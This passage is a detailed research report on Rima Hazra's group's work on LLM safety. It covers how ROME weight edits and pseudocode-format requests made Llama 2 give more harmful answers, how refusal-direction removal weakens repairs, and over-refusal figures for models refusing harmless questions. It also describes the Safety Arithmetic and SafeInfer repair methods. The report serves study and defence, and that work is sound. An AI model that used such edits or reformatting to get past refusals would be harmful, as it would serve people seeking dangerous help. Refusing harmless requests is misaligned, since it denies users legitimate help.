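# Rima Hazra's research on test-time safety alignment and red-teaming of language models

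## Rima Hazra's career and the ideas her safety papers rely on

Rima Hazra is a computer scientist at TCG CREST, a research institute in Kolkata, India. She studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a "token") after another. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. Hazra studies what breaks that training and how to restore safe behavior without retraining the model. In early 2024, Hazra, Layek and colleagues found in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* that writing a single harmful answer into a model's weights could make it answer other harmful questions too. Two repair methods, Safety Arithmetic and SafeInfer, followed within months. Her later papers extend this work to other languages, cultural norms and AI tutoring.

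### Career and collaborators

Hazra came to safety research late in her training. The CV on her website lists a bachelor's degree in computer science (2014), a master's in information technology from the National Institute of Technology Durgapur (2016), two teaching posts, and then a doctorate at IIT Kharagpur from 2018 to 2023. Her doctoral subjects were information retrieval, natural language processing and graph learning, which is machine learning on networks of linked items. Her papers from those years are about software communities, specifically how developers connect to one another, how severe a reported bug is, and which forum questions duplicate older ones.

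She became a postdoctoral researcher at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) in May 2023 and began working on safety there. In February 2025 she became a remote visiting researcher at INSAIT, an institute in Sofia, and in April an independent researcher. By December 2025 she was a senior postdoc at Eindhoven University of Technology. One TCG CREST profile, *Rima Hazra*, lists both postdoctoral posts as past and gives her title as research scientist, while TCG CREST's current profile lists her as an assistant professor. Hazra's home page also has the heading "National University of Singapore" but gives no dated post there. TCG CREST names that university only as an outside collaborator, so the heading is weak evidence that she worked there.

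Hazra has repeatedly written papers with four people. Animesh Mukherjee is a professor at IIT Kharagpur, Soujanya Poria was an assistant professor at SUTD when Hazra worked there, and Sayan Layek studied mechanical engineering at Kharagpur. The fourth, Somnath Banerjee, is now a technical leader at Cisco. His doctoral thesis at Kharagpur, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026), is based largely on joint papers with the others, and TCG CREST counts it among the doctoral work Hazra mentored.

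Judging by the order of authors' names, this work is better described as a group's research programme than as Hazra's alone, although she led the two papers on weights and editing. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, lists eleven items from 2024 to 2026 on its author page *Rima Hazra*. Banerjee is a co-author of ten and first author of six. Hazra is first author of three: *Sowing the Wind*, *Safety Arithmetic* and a 2026 benchmark for AI tutors. Poria is a co-author of only the two from 2024. SafeInfer, which was published elsewhere, also lists Banerjee first and puts Hazra last, a place that in this field often goes to a supervising author.

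Her research funding has been modest. TCG CREST lists about $15,000 from Google's PaliGemma programme in 2024 (listed as cloud credit on her own page), roughly 1.5 million rupees from Microsoft the same year with Mukherjee, and a joint Indian government grant of about 10 million rupees in 2025 for a project on attacks that exploit a model's reasoning. Singaporean public grants and a Microsoft research programme supported Safety Arithmetic.

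### Measuring whether a model is safe

A developer first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, then trains it further on good answers or on people's preferences between answers. The result is an *aligned model*, one that is helpful and refuses harmful requests. It should provide a soup recipe when asked, for example, but decline to explain how to breed a virus for biological warfare. Hazra usually tests Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from Meta with seven billion adjustable numbers, or weights.

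The *attack success rate* measures how often a model fails to decline harmful requests, so a lower rate is safer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the standard formula, which divides the number of answers judged unsafe by the number of harmful requests put to the model. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) measured a rate of 8.5% for unmodified Llama 2 on DangerousQA, a set of 200 toxic questions, which works out to 17 unsafe answers. The word "attack" is slightly misleading, since a bluntly worded question counts as much as a cunning one.

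Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers use a *judge model*, in these papers usually OpenAI's GPT-4, to label each answer safe or unsafe. If the question is how to use poetry to promote hatred, the judge labels a reply safe if it steers the user towards tolerance and unsafe if it supplies the method. The judge's errors affect the attack success rate, so rates from different papers are comparable only if the judge and its instructions were the same.

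A model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero, so safety papers also report *over-refusal*, which Hazra's group calls over-safety. This is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra and colleagues used XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, and found that Llama 2 refused 17.8% of the questions it should have answered. The model they set out to make safer was therefore already refusing too many harmless requests, even though it also complied too readily with harmful ones.

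### Changing a model after its training

The most common way to adapt a finished model is *fine-tuning*, a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. WizardMath, for example, is a general model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can also damage what the model learned earlier. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even harmless, practical datasets can weaken a model's refusals when the user has no bad intent. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some blame a few outlier examples in the data, and others blame overly aggressive training settings or the shape of the mathematical surface on which training takes place. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that fine-tuning damages a mechanism that routes harmful requests towards a refusal, which would also explain why safety is recoverable.

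*Model editing* is far more selective and aims to change one fact while leaving the rest alone. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that can make the model complete the sentence with "Paris" instead. Hazra uses ROME more than any other editor.

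ROME rests on a finding about where models keep facts. Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's internal representation of the subject ("Space Needle"), so that it lost the right answer, and then restored the clean internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Over 1,000 factual statements, the decisive states sat in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The editor treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table: a vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector v that stands for what the model recalls about it comes out. It computes k by averaging over short texts that end in "Space Needle", then searches for the v that makes "Paris" the likely continuation. Finally it replaces W with

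Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the wanted output and the current one. The new matrix satisfies Ŵk = v exactly and disturbs the table's other entries as little as possible. (A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name.) On a standard test of 10,000 facts, Meng and colleagues got the new answer 99.8% of the time. But the formula protects stored associations, and it has no term for refusals. Whether a model still declines harmful questions after an edit is something one has to measure separately, and that is the gap *Sowing the Wind* set out to fill.

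A *task vector* changes all of a model's weights at once. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). If a model's weights are θ₀ before fine-tuning on a task and θ₁ after it, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, the change in each weight. Adding τ to the original weights teaches the model the task. Subtracting it, usually after multiplying by a strength factor λ, should make the model worse at the task and leave its other abilities mostly intact.

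Hazra's harm vector, a task vector that comes from fine-tuning on harmful answers, derives directly from their toxicity experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Then they subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and its toxic share fell to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Two controls make the result convincing. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic text brought toxic outputs to zero, but only by destroying its ability to write, with perplexity rising above ten billion.

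*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding several task vectors works well only if they point in nearly independent directions. It also notes that neural networks are not linear, so combinations can behave in ways that simple sums would not predict. Subtracting harm similarly assumes that harmfulness occupies weights that useful skills do not depend on.

*Activation steering* changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. Each layer of the model passes a vector of numbers, called activations, to the next. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a strength factor and added it back in as the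 model processed a new prompt. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Steering can also make a model's writing worse. When Turner and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity in a model called OPT, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of clumsy text rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

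The last place to intervene is *decoding*. At every step, a model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the decoding procedure picks one. If "Sure" has a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 30% after a harmful request, raising "Sorry" above "Sure" is likely to change the whole answer, because each later token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a talk on the group's work, Mukherjee (2025) described SafeInfer in roughly this way, as turning "Sure" into "sorry". SafeInfer combines control over decoding with activation steering, while Safety Arithmetic combines steering with the subtraction of a harm vector.

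### Why repair a model without retraining it

Methods like these are called *test-time alignment*. They make a model safer after training by adjusting its weights, internal states or decoding. The case for them starts with how people use open models. *Safety Arithmetic*, by Hazra and colleagues, distinguishes models that people use as they are, fine-tune or edit. The company that did the original safety training controls only the first kind. A hospital or small firm that fine-tunes Llama on its own records may damage the model's refusals without noticing, and it lacks the human preference data and computing budget to repeat Meta's alignment work. Task arithmetic, by contrast, takes a single subtraction, and Ilharco and colleagues stress that the modified model needs no extra computation to run.

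These repairs are "training-free" only in the sense that the target model needs no training. Someone must still fine-tune a model on harmful answers to get the harm vector that is subtracted. The repairs also require access to weights or internal states, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have. An attacker with the same access can add the vector instead. In Ilharco's experiment, subtracting it produced a cleaner model, while adding it produced the one with 57% toxic output. Test-time alignment can therefore help users who want a safe model but does little against those who don't.

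### Stated views and the 2025 tutorial

Hazra's published opinions all come from co-authored texts, and most are technical. In *Sowing the Wind*, Hazra and colleagues call for editing methods that take ethics into account, and defend displaying harmful outputs as a way to get others working on the problem. They concede that ethical standards change over time and that grading the severity of a bad answer is partly subjective. The ethics statement of *Safety Arithmetic* calls for researchers, policymakers and industry to keep collaborating. The group also withheld the harmful answers in its dataset.

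Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2025) stated these ideas most fully in *Beyond Guardrails*, a half-day tutorial at the Asia-Pacific conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (AACL) in Mumbai on 23 December 2025. They argued that the field has to move beyond "refuse-lists" to defences that act on a model's internal mechanisms and take account of the language in use. They wrote that euphemism, role-play or a switch of language gets past the safeguards of even the most advanced models. They also wanted researchers to measure how much usefulness a model loses with each gain in safety.

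Their list of open problems is more specific. A model with access to files and the web can turn a small, innocent request into a risky action, so they want safeguards that detect this as it happens. A user can disguise the purchase of a restricted substance as arithmetic by splitting the quantity across several suppliers. Checking each message separately would miss this, so Banerjee and colleagues propose limits that persist through the whole conversation. They reject a single global policy on values because they think it either blocks too much or harms particular groups, and they prefer norms that fit the context within the bounds of law and fairness. The presenters took no position on AI legislation or catastrophic risk. Five of the seven papers they chose as case studies were their own, so the tutorial is better read as this group's research agenda than as a neutral survey of the field.

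## Early 2024: more harmful answers after model edits and pseudocode requests

In January 2024, Hazra and colleagues tested whether a model still refuses harmful questions after a ROME edit. They edited a single harmful answer into Llama-2-7b-chat and then asked it other harmful questions. The share of harmful answers doubled on questions from the same topic but barely changed on other topics. A month later, several of the same researchers found that the model also gave far more harmful answers when they asked for pseudocode, a rough outline of a computer program, instead of ordinary text. Both results hold for Llama 2, but the tables don't support all the claims in either paper.

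### One harmful answer in the weights

For the editing experiment, Hazra and colleagues built NicheHazardQA, a set of about 500 unethical questions. They generated the questions with a model that had little safety training and kept only those that a safety-trained model objected to answering. The experiment used the 378 questions on six topics: hate speech, fake news, cruelty and violence, conspiracy theories, manipulating learners, and weapons technology. For comparison, the researchers also used two older sets, DangerousQA and HarmfulQA. HarmfulQA has 1,960 harmful questions across ten academic subjects, such as history and mathematics.

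For each topic, the researchers picked one question at random and used ROME to insert a harmful answer to it. They asked the model the topic's remaining questions before and after the edit, and GPT-4 judged the answers. They also asked both versions 150 questions from the other topics.

When the questions were on the same topic as the edit, the average share of harmful answers rose from 28.5% to 58.7%. (This average, like any below that the papers do not print, is a simple mean of the published topic scores, calculated for this report.) The share rose from 19.5% to 67.3% for conspiracy theories and from 35.3% to 74.3% for weapons technology, but only from 30.7% to 38.4% for manipulating learners. When the questions were on other topics, the average rose from 31.4% to 33.8%. The researchers also read answers to questions that both versions had answered harmfully, and found the edited model's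 replies more blatant. The edited model's score on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge, stayed within 0.3 points of the original 46.9%, so a test of general ability alone would not have revealed the change.

The topic boundary probably arises because ROME ties the new answer to a subject phrase, and many questions within a topic contain nearly the same phrase. Several of the hate-speech questions, for example, differ mainly in the academic discipline the user wants to misuse, so an edit tied to "hate speech and discrimination" will affect all of them directly. On this reading, the edit mostly carried over to rewordings, as ROME is designed to do, and the model's refusals on other subjects stayed largely intact. Hazra and colleagues recommend editing as a tool for "topical red-teaming" that needs few resources, which fits this reading better than their broader warnings do.

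### What the 33% figure leaves out

Hazra and colleagues present it as a paradox that adding accurate information makes a model less safe. By "accurate" they mean a correct answer to a harmful question, and ChatGPT had flagged every answer they inserted as unethical. The experiment therefore shows that inserting one harmful answer leads a model to give more harmful answers to related questions. The researchers made no harmless edits for comparison, so the experiment is not evidence that an edit such as naming a company's new chief executive weakens a model's refusals.

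Their headline figure, that 33% of answers shifted from ethical to unethical, also ignores answers that shifted the other way. This matters little for ROME on Llama-2-7B, where only about 3% did. It matters much more in their other experiments, where they tried larger and different models, a second editor called MEMIT that spreads each change over several layers, and "chain of thought", an instruction to reason step by step.

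| Model and editor | Turned harmful (%) | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 33.0 | 28.5 | 58.7 | +30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 21.2 | 28.0 | 35.0 | +7.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, chain of thought | 27.1 | 19.9 | 33.8 | +13.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT, chain of thought | 13.2 | 19.9 | 19.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, ROME | 13.2 | 9.1 | 15.8 | +6.7 |
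| Mistral-7B, ROME | 13.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 | +2.8 |
| Gemma-7B, ROME | 18.9 | 16.2 | 24.2 | +8.0 |

Some of these averages combine large increases and decreases. In Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, the share of harmful answers rose from 11.0% to 39.4% on hate speech but fell from 47.2% to 23.5% on fake news. In Google's Gemma, it fell from 37.3% to 8.5% on weapons technology. A single edit sometimes makes a model refuse more often.

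The effects were also smaller on the older question sets. On HarmfulQA, the same-topic average rose only from 21.7% to 24.8% for Llama-2-7B and stayed at 8.3% for Llama-2-13B. On DangerousQA, Llama-2-7B's rate roughly doubled from 3.7% to 7.9%, but that is only about eight more harmful answers. The large increase was therefore limited to one model, one editor and one dataset, where each topic's score depends on one randomly chosen edit. Making more edits did not reliably increase the harm. With two to four edits, the share of answers that turned harmful kept rising for cruelty and violence, but for weapons technology it peaked at two edits and then fell.

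### Do harmless edits weaken refusals?

Later in 2024, Hazra and colleagues supplied part of the missing comparison in *Safety Arithmetic*. They wrote roughly 40 harmless questions with harmless answers, a set they call NoIntentEdit, on topics such as how many hours adults should sleep and the long-term effects of bullying. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat with one item at a time and measured its attack success rate on five sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench (520 instructions) and HEx-PHI (330 requests from eleven categories that model developers prohibit). After the edit about bullying, the model answered a question about controlling people through fear, which it had refused before the edit.

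Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) also applied ROME to the same model in *SafeInfer*, largely with the settings used in *Sowing the Wind*. The table gives attack success rates from both papers before any repair.

| Benchmark | Safety Arithmetic: unedited | Harmless edit | Harmful edit | SafeInfer: unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 8.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| AdvBench | 19.8 | 25.2 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
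| HarmfulQA | 24.0 | 25.2 | 26.8 | – | – |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 | 38.4 | 46.9 | 31.6 | 43.6 |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 49.1 | 24.5 |
| TechHazardQA | – | – | – | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| HarmEval | – | – | – | 12.7 | 18.2 |

The harmless edits raised the rate on all five benchmarks, but only by between 1.2 and 6.9 points. The increase on HEx-PHI was four answers out of 330, and the researchers give no error ranges. On AdvBench the harmless edit raised the rate more than the harmful one did, so changing the weights may be enough to weaken refusals, whatever the edit's content. The researchers describe one edited model per dataset, so it is unclear whether a different item from the 40 would have had the same effect.

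The items also differ from typical factual updates. Many touch on the same sensitive subjects as the tests, such as common forms of hate speech or the tactics of propagandists, and the answers run to a sentence or more. ROME's designers had in mind edits such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris. NoIntentEdit is the group's best evidence that innocent edits can do harm, but it does not cover routine corrections of a name or date.

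The *SafeInfer* results fit less well with a general warning. The edited model was less harmful than the original on three of the six benchmarks, and its rate of harmful answers halved on HEx-PHI. The average rate across all six fell slightly, from 28.1% to 25.5%. Banerjee and colleagues give the unedited model's rate on HarmEval, a benchmark they introduced, as 12.7% in this comparison but 21.6% in their main results. With the second figure, the edited model would be less harmful on four of the six benchmarks.

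The group's measurements of unedited Llama-2-7b-chat on DangerousQA vary just as widely, at 3.7% in *Sowing the Wind*, 8.5% in *Safety Arithmetic* and 12.5% in *SafeInfer*. Different samples and instructions to the judge probably explain much of this, but a five-point change after an edit is still no larger than the differences between the group's own measurements of an unchanged model. The same-topic effect of a harmful edit on NicheHazardQA is well above that level, at 12 to 30 points in all three papers, but the effect of harmless edits is not.

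### Asking for pseudocode

Editing a model requires access to its weights, but any user can ask for an answer in a different format. In *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (February 2024), Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, including Hazra, tested whether the requested format affects how harmful the answers are. They assembled TechHazardQA, a dataset of 7,745 harmful questions that could sensibly be answered in either prose or pseudocode. The questions cover seven areas, including biotechnology, cybersecurity, finance and social media. The team generated them using a model with weak safeguards, and people removed the harmless ones.

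The researchers gave both versions to two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B from the same company. GPT-4 again judged the answers. This time three engineering students also rated a random 30% of them, and agreed with GPT-4 in 97.5% of cases.

The judge rated 24.1% of Llama-2-7B's text answers and 82.6% of its pseudocode answers as harmful. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 9.7% and 47.1%. Mistral-7B gave about the same share of harmful answers in both formats, 66.0% for text and 63.2% for pseudocode. Mixtral gave more harmful answers in text (87.0%) than in pseudocode (69.5%). Banerjee and colleagues write that Mistral-7B's pseudocode was far more harmful on all but two of the seven topics, but their table shows a higher harmful share for pseudocode on only three.

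The split between the two families of models makes sense. Mixtral answered most harmful questions in plain text, so there were few refusals to get around. Llama 2 had been trained to refuse, and that training evidently worked much better on questions in prose than on programming tasks with the same content. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too few examples of benign pseudocode. Another possible cause is that the pseudocode request presented the question as a structured programming exercise with several steps, whereas the text version simply asked it. The experiment changed both the framing of the task and its format, and the results do not separate their effects.

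For *SafeInfer*, Banerjee and colleagues used a smaller version of TechHazardQA and found the same pattern for Llama. The share of harmful answers rose from 43.0% for text to 86.9% for the programming format. For Mistral-7B, it again fell, from 72.4% to 57.6%.

Neither chain-of-thought nor few-shot prompting offered much protection. For Llama-2-7B, chain of thought slightly raised the share of harmful pseudocode, to 86.9%, while few-shot prompting, in which the user first supplies a worked example, lowered it to 75.2%. The abstract's claim that pseudocode requests increase unethical answers by about 2 to 38% appears to come from this part of the study, where chain of thought caused increases of 1.7 to 38.4 points. That range understates the paper's most important result, the difference between text and pseudocode, which reaches 68.6 points for Llama-2-7B on chemical weapons.

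GPT-4 classified answers by whether they raised ethical concerns, and a program outline for a harmful purpose does so even if it is useless. Some of the published examples consist largely of placeholder functions that name a step without explaining how to carry it out. The 82.6% is therefore best read as the rate at which Llama-2-7B failed to refuse, and the share of answers that would have helped a criminal was probably much lower.

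### The edit that seemed to widen the gap

Banerjee and colleagues then combined the two lines of work and edited three of the models with ROME, using harmful questions and answers as before. They report that a single edit raised the tendency to produce harmful pseudocode rather than harmful text "from an average of 18.9% to 56.7%". Each figure is the rate of harmful pseudocode answers minus the rate of harmful text answers, in percentage points.

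The comparison is also between different sets of models. The first figure, 18.9, is the average gap for all four unedited models, and Mixtral's reversed result of −17.4 and Mistral-7B's −2.8 pull it down. The second figure matches the edited Llama-2-7B alone, to within a tenth of a point. Before the edit, the gap for that model was already 58.5. A like-for-like comparison, computed here from the topic scores, looks like this:

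| Model, plain request | Text: before → after (%) | Pseudocode: before → after (%) | Gap: before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.1 → 29.1 | 82.6 → 85.8 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.7 → 30.4 | 47.1 → 87.1 | 37.4 → 56.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0 → 32.4 | 63.2 → 89.5 | −2.8 → 57.1 |

For Llama-2-7B, the edit narrowed the gap slightly. Both kinds of harmful answer became more common, but text answers increased a little more. The paper's other two headline pairs of figures have the same flaw. With chain of thought, the paper reports that the gap rose from 31.9 to 56.6, but for Llama-2-7B it fell from 72.3 to 56.6. With few-shot prompting, the paper reports a rise from 22.8 to 65.7. The gap for Llama-2-7B did widen, but from 45.9 to 65.7, which is less than half the reported increase.

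The other two models seem to support the claim much better, since their gaps grew by 19 and 60 points. But Mistral-7B's gap grew partly because the harmful share of its text answers fell by half. Before editing, the three models' average rates for harmful text ranged from 9.7% to 66.0%. Afterwards, their rates were within four points of one another on all seven topics. It would be surprising for one harmful edit to make three such different models behave almost identically, and Banerjee and colleagues do not discuss this.

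The unedited scores also give Llama-2-13B an average of 26.3% harmful answers on the text version of NicheHazardQA, whereas *Sowing the Wind* reports 9.1% for the same model and questions. Someone would need to rerun these experiments before readers could rely much on the results for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The finding that Llama 2 refuses far less often when asked for pseudocode does not depend on those results.

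### Later evidence and newer models

Llama 2 and both Mistral models date from 2023. Later studies have examined model editing in much more detail, but mostly to answer other questions.

The closest test of ordinary factual updates still uses the old models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made long series of factual edits to these models and concluded that even a few dozen edits weaken safety. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which asks it to classify statements as toxic or not. Neither test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

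Damage to general ability is better documented. Twenty ROME edits barely changed Llama-2-7b-chat's MMLU score, but fifty lowered it from 45% to 27%, and a hundred brought it close to zero. Some edited models produced empty or random text. This complicates safety measurement, because a model that can't write a sentence can't give a harmful answer either, so its attack success rate is zero. Li and colleagues found that safety scores improved after a hundred edits, and they suspected that the models had simply broken.

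*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that long series of edits also cause problems in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every editing method tested eventually became less reliable, though at different speeds. Reliability here means whether the model still gives the answers that the edits inserted, so it doesn't cover refusals either. For ROME, it fell from 0.80 to zero.

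Researchers disagree about whether editing is mainly a threat or a remedy. *Position* (2025) argues that editing language models poses serious safety risks, while *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) recommends it as a fast way to remove unsafe knowledge between rounds of full safety training. Both can be right, because the outcome depends heavily on what the editor changes. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that weight edits designed to promote safety raised the safety score of Llama-2-7b-chat, the same model that Hazra's group had made less safe, from 49.9% to 88.1%. The edits also increased over-refusal from 60.1% to 66.4% on a test of borderline requests.

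Malicious edits still work on models released after Llama 2. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) inserted false, biased or harmful content into Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with seven or eight billion weights. Editing with ROME raised the share of test questions on which Llama 3 gave the planted answer from 22% to 99%. Mao and colleagues conclude that such edits are hard to detect because the models largely keep their general abilities. That conclusion fits the stable MMLU scores in *Sowing the Wind*, but is harder to reconcile with their own finding that the same edits scored only 42% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

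Larger and more recent models may be harder to corrupt through editing. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B was much more resistant to every editing technique tested, and attributed this to stronger safety training.

None of these studies inserts one ordinary fact into a newer model and counts its refusals before and after. That experiment would take few resources, and it is the one that matters most to a company that edits its models to keep them up to date. The evidence that harmless edits weaken refusals still comes from about 40 questions and a model from 2023.

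## Mid-2024: Safety Arithmetic and SafeInfer, two repairs without retraining

In June 2024 Hazra's group published two methods for making an already trained model refuse harmful requests more often. Safety Arithmetic changes the model's weights once and then steers its activations while it runs. SafeInfer leaves the weights alone, steers a single layer, and adjusts the probability of each possible next token. Both methods start by training a second model to be harmful. On Llama 2, both removed most harmful answers with little loss of general ability. Mistral still gave harmful answers to between a fifth and a half of direct requests with either method.

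### Subtracting harm from the weights

Hazra and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on every question in NicheHazardQA, their own set of unethical questions, each paired with a harmful answer. They then subtract the original model's weights from the copy's to get the harm vector.

Ilharco and colleagues had subtracted vectors like this one whole. Hazra and colleagues first keep only the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They took this trimming from TIES, a method for merging models, and use it to disturb the target model as little as possible. If τ′ is the trimmed vector and θ_t the model that needs repair, the new weights are

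θ̂ = θ_t − λτ′

Suppose a model has five weights, (1.00, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.10), and the harm vector is (0.50, −0.02, 0.03, −0.40, 0.01). Keeping only the two entries largest in magnitude leaves (0.50, 0, 0, −0.40, 0). Subtracting this from the weights with λ = 1 gives (0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 1.00, 0.10). Harmful training raised the first weight and lowered the fourth, so the repair reverses those two changes and leaves the other three weights unchanged. Safety Arithmetic sets λ between 2 and 3, which moves each selected weight back two to three times as far as harmful training moved it.

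The target can be the original model, a fine-tuned version such as WizardMath, or an edited model. For an edited model, the researchers compare it with the original to find the edited layer, then subtract the harm vector only in that layer and the ones directly before and after it. To do this, they set the vector to zero outside these layers and trim what remains. A ROME edit changes only one layer, so there is less reason to alter the whole network.

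### Steering towards safe answers

The second stage needs about 30 harmful questions, each written out once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. The researchers run both versions through the model, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and join them into one long vector per version. Subtracting the unsafe vector from the safe one gives a difference for each question. The steering vector is the *first principal direction* of these differences, the direction v that maximises the average of

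(vᵀh_safe − vᵀh_unsafe)²

where h_safe and h_unsafe are the two long vectors for a question and v has a fixed length. Put simply, it is the direction along which the safe and unsafe versions differ most. (Because of the square, v and −v score equally, so an implementation must separately pick the one that points towards safety.)

They split this vector back into one piece per layer, multiply it by 0.12, and add it to the activations at every layer and every token. Then they rescale each result to the activation's original length. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has a length of 5. Adding (1, 0) gives (4, 4), with a length of about 5.66, and rescaling gives roughly (3.54, 3.54). The activation's direction changes but its length doesn't, which helps preserve the model's other abilities. The additions take almost no computing time compared with running the model.

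### What each stage contributes

The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent.

| Repair | Llama 2 | Mistral | WizardMath | Llama 2 after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 25.2 |
| Subtract whole harm vector | 21.7 | 63.1 | 50.8 | 17.1 |
| Subtract trimmed harm vector | 12.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 12.3 |
| Steering only | 14.6 | 44.2 | 79.6 | 15.4 |
| Trimmed subtraction and steering | 6.2 | 24.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 |

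Trimming is essential for the two original models. The whole harm vector made Llama 2 slightly less safe on four of the five benchmarks and Mistral less safe on all five. But for WizardMath, the whole vector worked about as well as the trimmed one. Hazra and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be partly due to their settings, since they say they didn't search systematically for the best ones.

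Steering alone did not lower WizardMath's rate on AdvBench, and it raised the rate on HarmfulQA from 63.0% to 68.3%. But after the trimmed subtraction, the same kind of steering lowered the AdvBench rate by another 14 points. This is a good reason to use both stages, even where one seems useless by itself.

The result for edited models is stranger, because the edited Llama 2 was safer after repair than the repaired original on all five benchmarks, even though the subtraction changed only three of its 32 layers. On HarmfulQA, the rate was 1.1% for the edited model and 6.8% for the original. The order of the steps may explain this. Three layers hold about 9% of the model's weights, so if the 10% limit applies to the whole model, trimming removes almost nothing from them and the subtraction changes a much larger share of their weights.

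Fine-tuned models remained the hardest to repair. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned for programming gave harmful answers to 92.2% of AdvBench requests before the repair and 51.5% after it, a large improvement that still left the model unsafe.

### Costs and a stronger attacker

Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 46.9% to 45.6%. Its scores on two other reasoning tests fell by about as much, while its score on TruthfulQA rose from 45.1% to 61.5%. These results are good, but Hazra and colleagues overstate them when they write that they observed no degradation.

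Over-refusal also fell, from 17.8% to 8.7%, consistent with a drop from 41 to 20 refusals out of 230 harmless questions. This is unusual, since a model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too. The other models benefited less consistently. Mistral's over-refusal rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.7%, and the edited Llama 2's stayed at 16.1%.

The researchers also tested an attack that removes a model's "refusal direction", the internal direction most closely tied to refusing. On the HarmBench benchmark, the repaired Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 8.2% before the removal and 19.5% after it, compared with 26.4% for the attacked model without the repair. Hazra and colleagues call the repair a defence against attackers with full access to the model, but the 19.5% assumes that the attacker leaves the steering switched on. With only the weight subtraction, the rate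 was 22.0%, so most of the protection was gone.

### SafeInfer's vector and its harmful model

SafeInfer also has two stages. The first uses *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Banerjee and colleagues select heads that earlier research found influential across many ordinary tasks, so the selection isn't specific to safety. They then write roughly 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. They run these prompts through the model and average each selected head's output over all of them. The sum of these averages is the safety vector, which they multiply by 0.5 and add to the activations at the ninth layer.

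The second stage needs a harmful model from the same family as the target model, fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions and answers. At every step, SafeInfer compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and penalises the tokens to which the harmful model gives a higher probability than the target does.

The formula for the safe distribution in *SafeInfer*, M − λC, can't be read as subtracting ordinary probabilities, because the result can be negative. M is the target model's distribution, and C combines the target with the harmful model by taking the larger value for each token. Suppose the target gives "Sure", "Sorry" and all other tokens probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), and the harmful model gives them (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Taking the larger values and scaling them to sum to one gives C = (0.64, 0.32, 0.04). With the paper's setting of λ = 0.99, the subtraction would give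 "Sure" a probability of about −0.14.

The method underneath works on logarithms. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, add and subtract log-probabilities, divide by the sum of the weights (here 1 − λ), and convert the result back to probabilities. If p is a token's probability in the target and q its probability in the harmful model, their formula simplifies to this:

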